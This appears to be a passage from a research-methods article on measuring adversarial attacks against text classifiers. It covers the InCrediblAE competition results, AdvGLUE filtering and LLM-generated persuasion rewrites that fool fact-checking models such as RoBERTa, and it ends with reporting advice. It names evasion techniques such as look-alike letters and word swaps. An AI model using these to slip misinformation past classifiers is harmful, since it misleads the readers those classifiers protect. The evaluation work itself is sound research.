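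Very different attacks can get the same product. An attack that fools the classifier half the time with nearly perfect texts scores about the same as one that always fools it with texts half as good. Przybyła and colleagues therefore also publish the three factors, but these will be misleading too if BLEURT misjudges the meaning.

### The InCrediblAE competition

A 2024 competition gave a direct comparison between BODEGA scores and human judgement (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). Six teams attacked three classifiers, including a RoBERTa model trained on adversarial texts, on five kinds of text: biased news, propaganda, fact-checking claims, rumours and tweets about COVID-19. The average BODEGA score over all 15 combinations of classifier and text type decided the official ranking.

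For the human evaluation, the organisers took 100 successful texts per team from the attacks on RoBERTa's fact-checking and paired each with its original, making 600 pairs. One of six participants and one of six organisers judged each pair, with the differences highlighted, as "preserves the meaning", "changes the meaning" or "no sense". A third person settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two judges, measured by kappa, was 0.52.

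The table's third and fourth columns and the human judgements cover only the fact-checking test. The last column shows the share of texts that fooled the model multiplied by the share whose meaning people found intact.

| Team, in official order | Average BODEGA score | Fooled RoBERTa | BLEURT | Meaning preserved, according to people | Fooled the model and kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
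| OpenFact (words) | 0.746 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners (words) | 0.707 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz (look-alike letters, split words) | 0.486 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri (words) | 0.478 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP (words and characters) | 0.385 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI (look-alike letters) | 0.351 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

The official ranking is nearly the reverse of the human one (rank correlation −0.89). SINAI, which replaced letters with look-alikes, ranked last by official score but first in the human evaluation.

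These two results are consistent because people saw only texts that had fooled the model. SINAI's fact-checking score was low because it failed to fool the model on half the texts, but its BLEURT and character similarity were the highest of all. BLEURT did misrank two other entries, scoring TextTrojaners above MMU_NLP (0.84 against 0.78) when people accepted 7% of TextTrojaners' texts and 96% of MMU_NLP's.

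Neither ranking alone shows which attack is most effective on this test. In the last column, MMU_NLP is first and TurQUaz a close second, although a sample of 100 texts per team is too small to separate them. The two teams that lead the official ranking are at the bottom of this column.

Fact-checking is an unusually hard test for attacks that change words because, as the organisers note, changing a year from 1990 to 1991 can be enough to change the meaning. Human judges might therefore rate the word-based entries higher on propaganda or biased news, but nobody tested this. The annotators also judged only meaning, so the 99% for look-alike letters doesn't measure how suspicious the text looks. The organisers acknowledge that readers may refuse to engage with a message whose letters look odd.

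### People as the last filter

Researchers who want to build a test set rather than rank attacks can remove the bad texts. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five standard language tasks, including sentiment and sentence pairs. Automatic filters kept only texts that fooled all three models used for the attacks. Word-based attacks could change at most 15% of the words, and for attacks on whole sentences the filters kept the texts with the highest BERTScores.

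Annotators who had passed a training step then labelled the texts. Only around 10% of the generated texts got the original label from at least four of five annotators. This doesn't mean that the other 90% had all changed their label, because the rule is strict. If each annotator has an 80% chance of giving the original label, a text will pass only 74% of the time:

$$5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 0.8^5 \approx 0.74$$

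Strict filtering is sensible for a test set, because a wrong label would cause a model's correct answer to be counted as an error. But the remaining texts had already fooled several models, so a model's error rate on them isn't an attack success rate.

A filter on labels also lets through unnatural wording. In one Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2) example on AdvGLUE's examples page, a review calls a clever idea "far less funny" than the original film, and the altered version says "far smaller funny". Readers can still tell that the review is negative, but hardly anyone would write that phrase.

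In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims with 23 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, flag-waving and vague wording. They used people to filter the techniques rather than individual texts. Automatic similarity was no use as a filter. For example, the slogan "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" had a BERTScore of only 0.45 but was just as false as the original claim.

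The team had an annotator check 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each technique. The annotator saw the evidence and the rewritten claim but not the original, and decided whether the claim was true, false or impossible to verify. The team dropped the eight techniques that kept the right label in 80% of cases or fewer. Of the 450 claims from the other 15 techniques, 406 (90%) kept the right label, 37 became impossible to verify and seven had their labels reversed.

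With only 30 claims per technique, a single label can decide whether a technique is kept. "Appeal to Time" preserved 24 labels and was dropped, while "Name Calling" preserved 25 and was kept. The 90% figure is probably a little too high as well, because it comes from the same claims used to choose the techniques.

Errors that are rare among all the rewritten claims can be common among the ones an attack selects. In their harshest test, Leite and colleagues let the attacker try all 15 versions of a claim and keep the one that misled the model most. RoBERTa's accuracy on one collection fell from 94.3% to 16.4%, even when it was given the correct evidence. If the versions fail independently, about 79% of claims have at least one version with a flipped or unverifiable label, and about 21% have at least one with a flipped label. An attacker who looks for the model's errors will tend to pick those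 versions. Flipped labels alone are too rare to explain the drop, but only a human check of the selected versions could show how much of the drop reflects real mistakes by the model.

### What to report

- **The attempts.** Give the number of texts attacked and say whether it includes texts the model already got wrong. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack flips 450 of those, the success rate is 50% of the correctly labelled texts but 45% of the whole set.
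- **The filters.** For each one, name the exact model or set of vectors, the scale, the cut-off and the length of text it compares. State whether it compares with the original or with the previous version, and what it does with short texts and unknown words.
- **The origin of the cut-offs.** Explain how readers' ratings or another test led to them, and give the success rate at several cut-offs.
- **The search.** Report the number of queries and compare it with older searches under identical filters.
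- **The size of the changes.** Show how many texts have one change, two changes and so on, as well as the average. For character attacks, give the edit distance before and after any cleaning.
- **The human check.** Draw a random sample from the texts that fooled the model, add unaltered texts, and have several people judge whole texts. Print the exact questions and the level of agreement. Ask about label and meaning separately, and about suspicion if the attack has to get past a wary reader.
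- **The parts of any combined score.** Publish them next to the total.
- **The texts themselves.** Release the originals, the altered versions and the individual ratings, so that others can ask different questions about them.
- **The success rate after the human check.** Multiply the raw success rate by the share of sampled successes that people accept. If an attack fools the model on 60% of texts and people accept 40 out of 100 sampled successes, the result is 24%, with a margin of error from about 18% to 30%.
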